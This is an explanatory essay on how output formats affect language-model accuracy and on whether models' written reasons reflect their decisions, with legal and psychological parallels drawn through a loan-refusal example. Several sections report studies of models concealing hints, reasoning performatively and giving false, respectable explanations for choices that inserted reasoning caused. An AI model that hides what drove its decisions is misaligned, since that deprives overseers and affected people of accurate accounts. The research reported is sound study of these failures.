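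A schema can also be too small. GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the JSON had a place only for the answer. The lowest score in the study, 10%, came from GPT-4o mini with a forced function call, in which the developer describes a function, such as one that submits an answer, and requires the model to respond by filling in its inputs. The model did so without writing out any working first. When Fan made the call optional, the model used it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%, close to the 60% it got with the short prompt.

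### Formatting afterwards

If solving and formatting at the same time causes the trouble, a model should do better when it formats afterwards. Fan told the models to solve each problem in ordinary language and then, in the same response, convert the solution to JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% with the short prompt. GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. GPT-4o scored higher than it did with the short prompt, perhaps because the instruction to work in two phases itself helped.

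The delay may not fully explain the recovery, though. The JSON that Fan requested at the end had only three main fields, far fewer than the full schema used for comparison. Haiku had already scored 86.0% with a schema of about that size and no delay, so the smaller schema could account for its whole recovery. GPT-4o mini had scored only 47.1% under those conditions, so the delay probably did help it.

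Deng, Kung and Peng (2026), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, separate task-solving from formatting without postponing the formatting. A second component estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to valid output and adjusts the probabilities accordingly, so the prompt can deal mainly with the task. They report better results than with prompting or ordinary structured generation on mathematics and two other kinds of task.

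### Hard problems for a strong model

The strongest model Fan tested was Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced. On 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 96.2% with the short prompt and 91.0% with JSON. It got ten problems right only with the short prompt and three right only with JSON. If the format made no difference, each of those thirteen problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to three is then

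$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{13}{0}+\binom{13}{1}+\binom{13}{2}+\binom{13}{3}}{2^{13}} = \frac{756}{8192} \approx 0.092$$

That is weak evidence. Opus also lost four points on 198 graduate-level science questions, but that drop was not significant either. Combining the two sets gives $p = 0.024$, but Fan added that analysis after the fact, and the effect is no longer significant when a third set of 500 very hard problems is included. With extended thinking on, the gap on the competition problems shrank to three problems out of 133.

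Fan concludes that even the best models lose accuracy when the problems are hard enough. But Fan's rule of thumb is that structured output is safe when a model scores above 90% without it, and Opus lost accuracy on the competition problems despite scoring 96% without it. Either the rule has exceptions or Opus's loss was due to chance.

"Capacity" is also hard to define here. Haiku and Sonnet solved nearly the same share of the hard problems with the short prompt, so a developer can't tell from accuracy on a task which of them has capacity to spare. Fan proposes looking at how much a model writes, which developers can at least measure before they impose a format. On 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

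### What a null result can show

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios (*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, 2025). They compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML, another notation for labeled data, on eight sets of questions. Every prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer.

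They also varied the opening instruction, telling the model to act as an expert suited to the task, such as a mathematics teacher, or as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist. For each role, they compared answers to the same questions with and without the format, using the same kind of test as Fan. They combined the five results into one, allowing for the overlap in questions, and used a similar test to check whether the role mattered. From these results, they sorted each scenario into one of four groups, according to whether only the format, only the role, neither or both had an effect. A further test divided the group where both had an effect in two, making five possible causal structures.

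The causal terminology adds less than it may seem to. The researchers chose the format and kept the questions the same, so the format would have caused any reliable difference found in a plain comparison.

The number 48 is also misleading because Yuan and colleagues counted each of the 24 combinations of question set and format twice, once with a 5% threshold for significance and once with a 10% threshold. The format had a significant effect in two combinations at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold. If the format never mattered, chance alone would produce about one at 5% and two or three at 10%. One of the significant effects was an improvement, from 94.0% to 97.7% on the last-letter task with YAML.

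How much the other results show depends on GPT-4o's baseline accuracy. On GSM8K, it scored 95.4% in free text and 95.1% in JSON. The score could have fallen much further, so this is good evidence against a large loss on easy arithmetic, but not on harder tasks.

In other cases GPT-4o already scored near chance in free text, so JSON could hardly have lowered its score. One set of yes-or-no questions asked whether facts about a loan applicant, such as a low installment rate, implied bad credit. That is close to the judgment a bank would have to make about the roofer, and GPT-4o got 48% right. It also got 25% on 40 questions about computer networks, which is what guessing would get if every question had four options, as an example question did. JSON raised that score to 33%, but an eight-point change isn't significant with only 40 questions, so a loss of the same size could also have gone unnoticed.

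The follow-up tests support the claim that thinking protects a model better than they support the claim that easy tasks are safe. GPT-4.1 tracked objects through a series of swaps with 98.5% accuracy in free text but 85.9% in JSON, so the format did harm even though the task was easy for the model. The reasoning model o3 solved all of these problems in JSON. Small models were more sensitive to the format, as the capacity account predicts.

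Yuan and colleagues scored only whether the final answers were right. That would miss the kind of shift that *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* found with requests such as "Name a tree", because any tree is a correct answer.

### Steps a model would have skipped

A format can even help if it makes a model carry out a step it would otherwise skip. Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested this at Meta in *Agentic Code Reasoning* by asking Claude Opus 4.5 whether two proposed fixes for a software bug would give the same test results. The model could search and read the code but couldn't run it.

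The ordinary prompt let the model explain its reasoning in any form and answer yes or no. The template required it to state what each fix changed, trace what would happen in each test, give a counterexample if the results differed, and only then draw a conclusion. The template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% on 170 deliberately difficult pairs.

One pair of fixes changed how Django, a widely used web framework, prints the last two digits of a year. The first fix called a function named `format`. With the ordinary prompt, the model assumed this was Python's standard function, concluded that both fixes would print "76" for the year 476, and declared them equivalent. With the template, it searched for the definition and found that the file had its own `format` function, which accepts a date and fails when given a number, so the first fix would have crashed.

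The template contained hardly any special syntax, so it helped through its content. A bank might add a field for the roofer's income in each month of the year. A model that would have looked only at his latest payslip would then have to find his summer earnings as well.

Part of the gain could come from the model doing more work, since it took an average of 28 steps with the template and 10 without. Ugare and Chandra did not test a plain instruction that led the model to take as many steps. The template also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less consistently. Sonnet improved from 84.5% to 91.5% when checking fixes against a known correct one, barely changed on questions about code, and got slightly worse at locating bugs.

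The required content also has to suit the problem. In Fan's tests, the JSON prompt for multiple-choice questions called for an analysis of each option. Haiku gained 15 points on law, where going through the options is a sensible method, and lost 13 on physics, where the answer usually depends on a chain of calculations. Some gains also reflect poor free-text answers. Lee and colleagues found that OLMo 3.1 32B guessed on 16% of logic puzzles in free text, which a required reasoning field prevented.

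A model can fill in a field without doing the step properly. Opus sometimes filled in the trace by assuming what a function did, even though the template required it to check. On one question, it carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer that the template made look well researched.

### The explanation as a second text

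Suppose the bank takes all this advice. It lets the model think about the roofer's file for as long as it needs, then has it fill in two fields, "reason" and "decision". The format now does little harm to the decision because most of the reasoning is over before the format applies. But this also means that the "reason" field is a second text, separate from the reasoning, in which the model may shorten, tidy or replace what it wrote first.

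The second text can still be true, like the loan officer's tick at noon. It can even influence the decision, if the model writes the reason first and changes course while writing it. But accurate decisions are not evidence that the reasons are accurate. Fan and Yuan and colleagues gave credit for the right final answer, whatever the reasoning field contained.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) shows how far a model's thinking and its visible answer can diverge. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, Young searched both the thinking and the visible answer for words connected with the hint.

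| Where the words appeared | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Thinking and visible answer | 32.4 |
| Thinking only | 55.4 |
| Visible answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

The share of cases in which the words appeared only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5 27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used the words in its thinking 93% of the time but in none of its 819 visible answers.

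These figures are rough. A word such as "pattern" or "source" can appear without referring to the hint, and long thinking is more likely to contain such a word than a short answer is. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. The visible answers had no fixed format like one a bank would use, and models might mention the hints more or less often if they had to fill in a field explicitly for what influenced the decision.

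Still, the visible answer often left out something that the thinking had mentioned, while the reverse almost never happened. So a bank that separates thinking from formatting to protect its decisions has to test the stated reasons separately. If the model correctly refuses the roofer because of his debts and then writes "limited credit experience", the response will still pass an accuracy test.

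## The view that the explanation is written after the decision

On the most sceptical view, people usually decide first and look for reasons afterwards, so it is not unusual for them to give a false reason for a sound decision. Lawyers and psychologists developed this view about people, and researchers have more recently looked for the same order inside language models.

### Judges

The legal realists, a group of American lawyers and scholars active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, applied the idea to courts. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, mostly begin with a rough conclusion and then look for premises that will support it. On the traditional account, judges instead start from the rules and the facts and work out the result. Frank drew on Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, who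 had admitted in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he brooded over a case until he had a hunch.

Frank thought the facts were as flexible as the rules, because a trial judge chooses which witnesses to believe. The loan officer has similar freedom. She can use the roofer's January earnings if she wants to refuse him for insufficient income, or average his earnings over the whole year if she wants to approve him.

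But Frank also thought that a judge who can't find acceptable arguments for a conclusion will normally give it up and try another. So even on his account, having to explain a decision can change it, and defenders of reason-giving requirements emphasize this effect much more than he did. The realists had no good way to measure how often it happens. They relied largely on judges' descriptions of their own work and on differences between courts that heard similar cases.

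### Shoppers

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson drew on experiments to argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their view, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

In one experiment, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position might have played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

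Nisbett and Wilson accepted that such explanations can be correct. On their theory, people will name the real cause if it is one that readily comes to mind, but an onlooker would name it too. If debts were the cause of the officer's decision, she may well be right to cite "excessive obligations", because everyone knows that lenders care about debts. She is less likely to identify an influence that nobody expects, such as where the roofer's file lay in the pile.

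Smith and Miller made the main reply in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), which is that the experiment asked shoppers about something they had no way to observe. The effect of position shows up only when someone compares many shoppers, and each shopper made one choice from one row. Newell and Shanks added in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that position may not have been the immediate cause. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to the next pair unless it seems worse. She ends up on the right because of a series of judgments about quality, so "this pair seemed nicer" is a fair report of why she chose it.

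If the reply is right, the shopper's explanation is true but incomplete. Similarly, the officer's distrust of seasonal work might make the roofer's debts seem heavier to her than the same debts would if he were a teacher. Her stated reason, "excessive obligations," would then be true, but a manager couldn't learn from it why roofers keep getting refused.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

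Researchers can try to detect whether an open-weight language model chose its answer before giving its reasons, by looking inside the model in a way that was impossible with the shoppers. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple calculation that uses those numbers to predict something, such as the answer the model will eventually give.

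*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports probes on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports was plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written any reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

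$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in activation space. For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations at the colon point in that direction. The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The table shows averages over the five models. For the last two columns, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and either replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis or altered the reasoning to point to the wrong answer.

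| Task | Probe's AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed with reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed with misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 | 7 | 68 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 | 1 | 18 |
| Sports | 0.910 | 9.4 | 24 | 36 |
| Logic | 0.748 | 9.7 | 6 | 32 |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, and reasoning hardly improved the models' accuracy. This is what we would expect if the sceptical view were right. The probe did much worse on the logic questions, presumably because the models worked out more of the answer while writing.

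However, being able to predict an answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has already settled on it. Anyone who sees that the roofer owes more than he earns can predict a refusal before the officer has opened his file. The probe may likewise be detecting a feature of the question that usually leads to "no". The researchers think that it detects general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer. The last column also shows that the models could still change their answers. On the anachronism questions, where the probe was nearly perfect, misleading reasoning changed two-thirds of the answers.

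### Steering the answer

To find out whether the direction $w$ influences the answer or merely predicts it, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model and may change its answer, so the researchers also steered along random directions of the same length. Steering along $w$ changed more answers than steering along random directions in every combination of model and task.

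The written reasoning often changed too. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible. When the researchers pushed it toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

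The Messi case looks much like Frank's judge, who starts with a conclusion and finds premises for it, but it was not typical. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, another language model classified 47 as using false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 as drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Those 108 responses, more than half of the sample, look more like confusion than rationalization.

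The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly rather than by changing an earlier decision. The method also failed on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, where steering along the probe's direction worked hardly better than steering in a random direction. The experiment shows that small models without a thinking phase can produce reasons to fit an answer, but it is weak evidence about how often they do so when nobody is steering them.

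### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall across many subjects, and from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. At many points in each model's thinking, they tried to predict its final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's activations, ran a forced-answer test that made the model stop thinking and choose, and had a second language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the text indicated.

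On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers accurately predicted the final answer from the start, while the second model could not predict it until later. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of thinking performative. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the thinking began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

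On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy rose during the thinking. A difference of zero means that the text revealed the answer as fast as the activations did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the text revealed the answer more slowly than the activations did even on the hard questions.

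"Performative" may be too strong a word for the reasoning on easy questions. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer will be wrong about one time in ten, so checking it is not just for show. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was answering a question about Python 3, and the probe's confidence had risen to 90% for an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

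Boppana and colleagues also found that moments of doubt or sudden realization were rarer in responses where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, occurring in 2.0% of steps compared with 4.5% in other responses. This suggests that such moments often reflect real uncertainty, though the model sometimes wrote as if it were reconsidering even when the probe's confidence stayed high.

#### Planting a mistake

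A probe shows when an answer becomes predictable. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the written steps affect the answer. They took a problem a model had solved correctly, inserted a mistake into one step, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

They used the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the exam questions in MMLU and the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often each model followed the mistake, with its normal accuracy on the task in brackets.

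| Task | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 (86.5) | 12.4 (55.3) | 5.1 (38.5) |
| MMLU | 22.3 (74.8) | 62.8 (40.8) | 2.7 (52.4) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9 (57.9) | 65.5 (40.1) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Gemma and Llama followed the mistake more often on tasks they found harder. This makes sense, since a model that can solve a problem without the written reasoning can check that reasoning against its own answer. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, followed few mistakes on any task, and its results on MMLU did not fit this pattern.

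The comparison between tasks isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the GSM8K solutions and inserted misleading statements in the others. When they also inserted misleading statements in GSM8K solutions, Gemma followed only 6.5% of them, so the type of mistake doesn't explain the low rate there. The type mattered much more on harder arithmetic, where Gemma followed 64.5% of changed numbers in multistep calculations but only 18.6% of misleading statements. Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains and the type of mistake for 0.8%, which understates how much the type mattered on those problems.

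Some of the labels were also wrong. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the tasks stays the same but the gaps are smaller. The cleanest evidence comes from within MMLU, where the question format and types of mistake were the same throughout. Gemma followed 7.5% of mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a subject called global facts.

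Together with the probes, these results suggest that the sceptical view is mostly right about easy questions but mostly wrong about hard ones. Which questions are hard depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues could read the answer to MMLU questions at the start less accurately in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 than in the full model. On the same bank form, the explanation could therefore follow the decision or help determine it. If the roofer's debts plainly exceed his income, a capable model has probably reached a refusal before it writes a reason. If the decision depends on spreading seven months of earnings over twelve and subtracting three kinds of repayment, the written steps may well determine it.

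### Asking for steps that matter

A bank choosing a form of explanation might want one that makes the written steps matter more. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried to achieve this with two changes to a prompt. To measure how much the steps mattered, they deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Step necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer.

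Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One prompt told the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. Step necessity was 15.4% with this prompt, compared with 14.1% with the ordinary prompt. They conclude that the model wrote about the importance of its steps without making them important.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the model also wrote more steps, 17.6 on average instead of 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the necessity rates gives about 2.7 steps per response whose deletion changed the answer, up from 1.7. Some of the increase could be accidental, since every extra deletion is another chance for the answer to flip.

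The second prompt, which asked the model to break down the key indicators of sentiment one by one, raised step necessity from 11.9% to 20.6% but lowered accuracy from 95% to 76%. The model may simply have been less sure of its answers, so that a smaller disturbance could change them. A bank would not want to make its explanations more influential at the expense of accuracy.

Step necessity also misses some kinds of dependence. Kimi K2.5 solved 2% of a set of arithmetic problems when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first, so its answers clearly depended on the reasoning. Yet deleting any single step changed only about 1% of its answers. The steps probably overlapped enough for the model to work out the deleted one from the others.

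Basu and Chakraborty argue that overlap can't explain the lowest scores. GPT-5.4 had a step necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, and they calculate that the model would need a thousand independent lines of reasoning to score that low through overlap alone. But two would be enough if either led to the answer by itself, because deleting a step from one would leave the other intact, so the answer wouldn't change and the score would be zero.

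The content of the case had a clearer effect than the wording of the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one cue or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. With conflicting cues, step necessity rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for gpt-oss-120b. The roofer's file also has conflicting cues, with high earnings in summer and low earnings in winter.

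Difficulty isn't the only factor. OpenAI's o4-mini had a step necessity of 88% even on ordinary film reviews, which are easy. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to the model's training.

#### With and without prescribed steps

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compared formats more directly in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They gave mathematics problems to Qwen3 30B and, in their main experiments, required numbered steps, each with "Subgoal", "Reasoning" and "Result" fields. They also ran a version in which the model could lay out its reasoning in any format.

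Their measure compares what a step logically rests on with what the model used to produce it. For each step, another language model identifies the earlier steps that support it. Liu and colleagues then calculate how much those supporting steps change the model's predictions for the text of the new step ($D_2$), and how much the rest of the earlier reasoning changes them further ($D_1$). The unfaithfulness score is

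$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

The roofer's total debt should follow from the three listed loans. If removing a remark about winter weather also changes the model's prediction of the total, that change counts toward $D_1$.

| Unfaithfulness score | With prescribed steps (%) | Without prescribed steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Final answer | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Final answer, after a hint that the model had to conceal | 5.0 | 18.5 |

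On this measure, the prescribed steps made the reasoning look considerably more faithful. For the last row, Liu and colleagues told the model what an expert thought the answer was and instructed it not to mention this. The hint raised the final-answer score by about two points with the prescribed steps and nine without them.

But they ran the second version to check that their measure works on ordinary text, not to test the format fairly. The two columns cover different subsets of questions. Without prescribed steps, a separate model also had to divide the text into steps, and a different division can change the score. The measure covers only how parts of the written text depend on one another, so a model that had already chosen its answer could still write steps that fit together well.

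### The answer at the end of the reasoning

The format may also have lowered the final-answer score by placing a "Result" field just before the answer. If the last result is 42, the model needs little else to give the final answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that a similar problem affects many studies that corrupt reasoning steps to see which ones matter. The standard solutions to GSM8K problems end with a line such as "The answer is 24". A model that reads a corrupted solution may be copying that line regardless of the steps above it.

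Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 3B these solutions with the last third of each corrupted, and accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line and left the other steps in place, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The first result alone would normally suggest that the final steps are important.

A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen 2.5 3B accuracy (%) | Qwen3 8B accuracy (%) |
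|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 99 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

The answer line had the larger effect. Garcia says less about the bottom two rows, where correct steps raised accuracy by 38 points in one model and 31 in the other. The models used the steps when the answer line was wrong, but not reliably.

The problem also seems to shrink in larger models. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5 7B followed that line every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so 1% of the time. These models were reading finished solutions, not writing their own. When Garcia tested models as they wrote, the models had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. This is consistent with the probe results on anachronisms, since arithmetic problems usually require some working.

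Garcia's objection applies to some of the evidence on difficulty more than the rest. Jia and Mu deleted everything after the planted mistake, including the original answer line. But some of their misleading statements gave a wrong answer, and a model that followed one may have copied that answer rather than reasoned from a bad step. The changed numbers in multistep arithmetic are less open to this objection, and Gemma followed those far more often than it followed changed numbers in the easier GSM8K problems.

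The decision field in a form is also an answer line. Suppose the bank passes the completed JSON to a second, small model, which writes the letter to the roofer. If the reasons favour approval but the "decision" field contains "refuse", Garcia's results suggest that the letter will usually be a refusal.

### Reasons that work and go unmentioned

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning changes a model's answer and whether the model reports that influence. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and chose 50 requests for which one item appeared almost every time. They then inserted a sentence into the model's thinking that told it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave an extreme reason, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans,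 while others gave a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

All three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time when no sentence was inserted. After inserting a sentence, Hao and colleagues asked the model why the item was missing and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still included the item (%) | Explanations that gave the inserted reason (%) |
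|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | Extreme | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | Plausible | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Extreme | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Plausible | 13.9 | 14.2 |

The inserted reasoning usually changed the list, which suggests that written reasoning can affect the answer. But the explanations that followed were mostly false. They typically gave a respectable alternative reason, such as covering a range of scientific fields.

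The percentages in the last column may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question for all 30,000 responses with an inserted sentence, but some of those responses still listed the item, so the model had no omission to explain. This can't explain the difference between extreme and plausible reasons in Qwen3 235B, because that model dropped the item about equally often with both.

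Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no record of what had influenced them. The models did in at least some cases, since one explanation accurately described an instruction in the model's private thinking to avoid Einstein. Qwen3 235B gave the plausible reasons four times as often as the extreme ones, so lack of access can't be the whole problem. How presentable the reason was also seems to have mattered. If a model refused the roofer because it had reasoned against seasonal workers, a form that offered only respectable reasons would make it even easier to omit the real one.

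## The view that a duty to give reasons disciplines the decision

A stated reason can constrain the person who gives it even if it isn't her real reason. Suppose the loan officer refuses the roofer because she distrusts seasonal work, but writes that his repayments take up 45% of his income. The next day she sees a dentist whose repayments also take up 45%. If she approves the dentist and someone compares the two files, she will have to explain the difference. If she foresees this before she decides the roofer's case, she may decide it differently.

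Defenders of reason-giving requirements can therefore accept much of what the legal realists said about judges who decide first and look for reasons later. Their view requires only that some decisions are hard to justify in writing, and that people avoid those decisions when they know they will have to justify them.

### What a stated reason commits people to

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, made an influential version of the argument in "Giving Reasons" (1995) and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He begins by observing that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because her patient had high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe statins to other patients too, though something else may outweigh it.

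Schauer then compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on it, so a court that gives a reason takes on a presumptive commitment to follow it in later cases. Since the reason covers cases that the court has not yet seen, giving it reduces the court's freedom to decide them. If $a$ is the roofer, $F$ is having repayments above some level and $R$ is refusal, the officer's explanation works like this:

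$$R(a) \text{ because } F(a) \quad \longrightarrow \quad F(x) \Rightarrow R(x) \text{ for every applicant } x, \text{ other things being equal}$$

This conclusion is about later applicants. The duty changes what happens to the roofer only if the officer also thinks ahead to what her reason would commit her to, dislikes it, and has no more convenient reason available.

She will often have one, because writers can choose how general to be. Schauer's example is *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo held a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective car that the injured man had not bought directly from the company. Cardozo's reason applied to manufacturers in general, but he could have reached the same result with a reason about car manufacturers, or only about Buicks. Likewise, if the officer writes that she refused "a roofer with three loans and no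 winter income", her reason does not commit her to any decision about dentists.

A reason can also be too vague to commit anyone. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens 2020) discusses *Dillon v. Legg*, a 1968 case about damages for emotional injury. The California Supreme Court rejected the existing rule, which limited claims to people who had been in physical danger themselves, but declined to replace it with another. The court made awards depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, but gave no definite guidance on what that meant.

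Foreseeability is a very general reason, since it applies to every claim of this kind, but a judge could use it to either allow or reject the next claim. Schauer holds that broader reasons constrain a court more, which seems right only if the reason is also definite enough to favour one side. "Unsatisfactory credit profile" would cover every applicant the officer sees, so it would not help her decide whom to refuse.

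A court may not keep even a definite commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying houses because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own action when a court enforces it. Applied consistently, that reason would also have stopped courts from enforcing a will with a racist condition, or from removing a trespasser whom the owner had excluded because of race. Schauer reports that the Court was unwilling to go that far and avoided mentioning *Shelley* in later cases where the question came up.

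He still thinks that stated reasons matter, because a lawyer who has to explain away a court's earlier words starts at a disadvantage. How much they matter depends on the institution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, courts in some legal systems may justify their decisions only by other legal materials, such as legislation, and not by an earlier decision alone. Stated reasons constrain a bank's officers even less if the bank files its refusal forms and never compares them.

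### Opinions that won't write

Judges' own accounts suggest that writing an opinion can change the decision it explains. Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge in Washington, describes this in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995). After reading the briefs and hearing argument, the panel agrees on a result and one judge writes the opinion. Wald thinks the writing is the real test, and says it is not so unusual for the writer to switch the rationale or the result midway because "it just won't write".

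The duty to explain changes the decision only when it changes the result, since a new rationale for the same result is only a change in the explanation. Wald doesn't say how often each happens. Some of the changes of mind could also come from the extra time rather than the writing, since judges can spend weeks or months on a published opinion but often finish an unpublished one within hours or days.

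Schauer uses the same expression as evidence for nearly the opposite point. If judges talk about judgments that "won't write", they must have had a judgment in mind before they looked for legal support. The two readings are compatible, since even Frank accepted that judges normally give up a conclusion they can't support.

Wald offers more direct evidence that judges care about being bound by a stated reason, and that this can affect their votes. She has seen judges who would otherwise have dissented go along with a result they disliked, as long as the court did not make it a precedent.

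Her account also shows why an opinion may not report anyone's actual reasoning. At least one other judge has to join an opinion before it can serve as a precedent, so the writer will choose a rationale that wins a majority, even if she prefers another. If the panel disagrees about some issue, she may leave it out or dismiss it with a stock phrase. The opinion may be careful and consistent but still omit what persuaded her.

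### Four ways the duty could work

In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2021) distinguishes three ways in which having to give reasons could improve official behavior. Schauer's argument about later cases adds a fourth.

- **Deliberation:** The officer thinks harder because she has to write something. She adds up the roofer's debts and notices that one loan ends next month.
- **Review:** Somebody with the power to overturn her decision can read the reason and reject it. Stiglitz credits this point to Martin Shapiro's *The Giving Reasons Requirement* (1992), among others.
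- **Reputation:** She wants colleagues to think well of her. Federal judges keep their jobs and salaries however badly they reason, but other lawyers read their opinions.
- **Later cases:** She doesn't want today's reason to force her hand tomorrow.

Deliberation is the only one of these that could work if nobody ever read the form. But it only works if she writes, or at least plans what she will write, while she is still willing to change her mind. Review, reputation and later cases work because she anticipates them, so they could affect her decision even if she fills in the form afterwards, as long as she knew beforehand that she would have to.

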